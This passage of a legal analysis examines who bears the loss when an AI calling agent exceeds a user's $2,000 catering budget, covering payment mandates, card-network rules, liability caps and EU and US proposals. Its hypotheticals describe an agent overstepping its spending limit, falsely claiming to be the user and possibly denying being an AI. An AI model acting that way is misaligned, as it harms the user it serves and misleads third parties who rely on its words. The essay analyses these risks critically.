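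If Ana is available, she can skip the conditions and approve Ben's final checkout herself. Ben can also require her to come back and confirm when her request is too vague for him to be sure he can meet it.

Ordinary code must do all the checking, so nobody can persuade it to accept $2,600 against a $2,000 limit. Ana's calling agent lacked this safeguard. But the protocol's documentation gives the budget as an example of a condition in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, not Ben. A $500 deposit would pass a $2,000 budget check there. To stop the deal, Ana's checkout mandate would also have to limit the total price, because that is the mandate Ben's system checks.

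Where the limit is recorded also affects the contract. If Ben's system receives a checkout mandate with a $2,000 ceiling, he can no longer claim he reasonably believed Ana had agreed to more. If only the payment companies see the limit, the rule on undisclosed principals could still hold her to $2,600. But a buyer may have a good reason to keep the limit secret, since a caterer who sees a $2,000 ceiling on an $1,800 order could reject the order and ask for $2,000.

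None of this works on an ordinary phone call, because Ben has no system to send a signed checkout. A provider could do something similar by texting him a link to the mandate before he buys any food. He would see who the customer was, which the European Commission wants AI callers to disclose, and how much she had agreed to pay.

### Disputes that the records settle

Suppose Ana tells her card issuer that she never approved a catering order. If the signed records show that she allowed up to $2,000 and Ben's checkout was for $1,900, she will probably lose the dispute. If the checkout was for $2,600, the outcome depends on who should have caught the excess. Ben's system would be at fault if her price limit was in the checkout mandate, and the payment companies would be at fault if the charge exceeded the budget in the payment mandate. AP2 treats verified mandates and receipts as evidence of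 what each party saw but leaves the dispute procedure to others.

Mastercard and Google have developed a compatible scheme called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard says it combines the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the AI agent and the resulting purchase in one record that all sides can use in a dispute. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists dispute resolution as out of scope, so card networks and issuers will have to decide what the record proves.

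Signed records help much less when the dispute is about something the user never specified. In Goodwin's example, an AI agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. The same problem would arise if Ana allowed $2,000 for a caterer and the agent chose one whose kitchen was four hours away.

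They also don't show whether the seller fulfilled the contract. Ben's signature on the menu, for example, would not prove that he turned up. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft procedure for disputes between AI agents, starts from the point that valid cryptographic proof is different from a fulfilled contract.

A record can also look perfect when the provider has steered the purchase. In February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Google about its plan to let people buy goods inside Gemini, and raised the risk that Google and retailers might "manipulate consumers into spending more" (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, *Sen. Warren wants to know what Google Gemini's built-in checkout means*, 2026). If Ana's agent spent her full $2,000 with a caterer who had paid the provider for referrals, every signature would still be valid. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought such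 hidden loyalties could break the laws against deceptive business practices.

### A card company that offers to pay

In April 2026 American Express promised to cover some mistakes by AI agents (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The protection works much like insurance that comes with the card. The terms published with American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe it as a future benefit for US credit cards. It would cover purchases that deviate from what the cardholder approved, plus other reasonable charges that follow directly from the mistake. The AI agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the approved instructions. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible.

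Ana's $500 would qualify if the recorded instructions included the $2,000 limit on the whole job. It is uncertain whether "other reasonable charges" would include the $1,300 she might owe Ben, since that is a contract debt rather than a fee. The company can also refuse claims where the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A user who asks for the best caterer under $2,000 would have a claim about the price but probably not about the food.

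### Can Ana recover from the provider?

Visa requires companies that offer AI payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits and keep records. Goodwin, a law firm, notes that following these rules protects a provider from the network's fines but not from claims by its own customers. The firm regards the question of whether the user or the provider is liable as open. The answer will depend on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist.

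Ana's best claim is for breach of contract, especially if the app had a box for a spending limit and she filled it in. If the deal binds her, refusing the party costs her $1,800 and leaves her with no food, but her loss for the purposes of the claim is smaller than that. The provider would say that she had to limit her losses, just as Ben does, by going ahead with the party, paying $2,600 and claiming the $600 difference.

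Terms of service often limit even that claim. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Google's US terms of May 2024 used the same formula with $200 in place of $100. If a calling service that cost $50 a month had a cap like OpenAI's, a customer of one year could recover up to $600, which would just cover Ana's overrun, while a customer of two months could recover up to $100. Under the same cap, the user would bear almost the whole loss from the call where the AI agent agrees to $26,000.

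Courts enforced similar limits against telegraph users. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), a one-letter error in a merchant's telegram led his agent to buy about 300,000 pounds of wool. The company's form limited its liability to the price of the message unless the sender paid extra to have it repeated back, and the US Supreme Court upheld the limit. An AI provider could make the same argument if it offered Ana a confirmation step before each deal and she turned it off. The argument is weaker if she had no option to confirm deals. Many states also refuse to enforce liability caps in cases of fraud or deliberate harm, which could matter if a provider instructed its software to deny being an AI.

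A negligence claim is unlikely to let Ana recover more than the cap. Under the economic loss rule, people generally cannot use negligence law to recover purely financial losses that arise from a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a borrower's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change his loan. The cost of suing is another obstacle. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that most online providers require arbitration and restrict class actions, and participants at its symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims.

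Regulation E may also help the customer if the provider handles the payment itself. Under the CFPB's FAQs, a non-bank company counts as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Such a company must investigate errors, including incorrect as well as unauthorized transfers, and its terms cannot waive the customer's rights under the statute. This would help most if the AI agent had agreed to a $500 deposit and the provider's system had sent $5,000. It would help Ana less, because Ben received exactly the deposit he was promised.

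### Can Ben recover from the provider?

Ben never accepted the provider's terms, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause binds him. But the economic loss rule, which also restricts claims by strangers, is an obstacle to his claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that lost trade after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes. The court was concerned about liability to an almost unlimited number of people.

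California makes an exception where the defendant and the injured person have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor who was late in renovating an airport restaurant could be liable to the restaurant's operator for lost business, although his contract was with the county that owned the building. The renovation was meant to affect the operator. Ben can argue that the call he received from the provider's software was likewise meant to affect him, and his loss is limited to one job. The provider can reply that it signed up Ana without knowing that Ben existed. Courts elsewhere may apply the rule more strictly.

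Ben could also sue the provider for negligent misrepresentation, which covers financial loss, arguing that the false "yes" was false information given to him in the course of its business. The provider would say that Ana was the speaker and the software was her tool. A district judge was not persuaded by a similar argument from Perplexity, but the appeals court accepted it when it set aside Amazon's injunction. If Ben got past that argument, he would have a stronger case for carelessness against the provider than against Ana. The provider could have tested how the agent answers "Is that Ana?" and, as Goodwin's advice to payment companies implies, made it pause for confirmation when an amount is unusual. In California, AB 316 would stop the provider from blaming the AI's autonomy.

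His reliance loss is only $200 if he keeps the deposit, so he has little reason to sue alone. But if a provider's agents broke their limits 500 times a month and each time a counterparty lost $200, the provider would cause $100,000 in losses a month. The counterparties never agreed to arbitration, so they could try a class action. Each would have to show that the call misled them and that they spent money as a result, which makes it hard to treat their claims as a class. The federal robocall law provides a fixed $500 without that proof, so a lawyer would probably start with that claim.

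### The EU's new product rules leave out financial loss

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases. The company cannot exclude its liability in its terms.

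The directive would help one of Ana's guests more than it would help Ana. Suppose she tells her AI agent that a guest has a nut allergy, the agent doesn't mention it on the call, and the guest ends up in hospital. The guest could claim from the provider for the injury, even without a contract with it.

Overspending is different because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss does not trigger liability, so the directive does not cover Ana's €600 or Ben's lost profit. Ben might describe his €700 of spoiled food as damaged property, but the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

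A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with money claims. The Commission's 2022 draft would have applied to damage caused by AI wherever national law already allowed a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

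Ben would have gained less from it than its title suggests. An AI agent that hires caterers is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so the power to order disclosure would probably not have applied. The presumption would have linked the provider's fault to the agent's words, but he would still have had to prove that those words caused his loss. He therefore has to rely on national law, such as the German rule on breaches of protective statutes.

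### A US proposal to make developers liable

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, is broader. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. Ben is a third party, and nobody intended the AI agent to claim to be Ana or to accept $2,600.

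The draft is aimed at frontier AI, the most advanced models, so the liable company might be the model's developer rather than the company that sold Ana the calling service. That would make sense if the model had acted against its instructions in a way no customer could prevent. It makes less sense for the $2,600 loss, which the calling service could have prevented with a simple check. A developer made to pay for such losses would probably pass the cost on through its contracts with the services that use its model.

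It is also unclear whether a bad bargain counts as an action "against" someone. The phrase fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers more naturally than one that hires an overpriced caterer. Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
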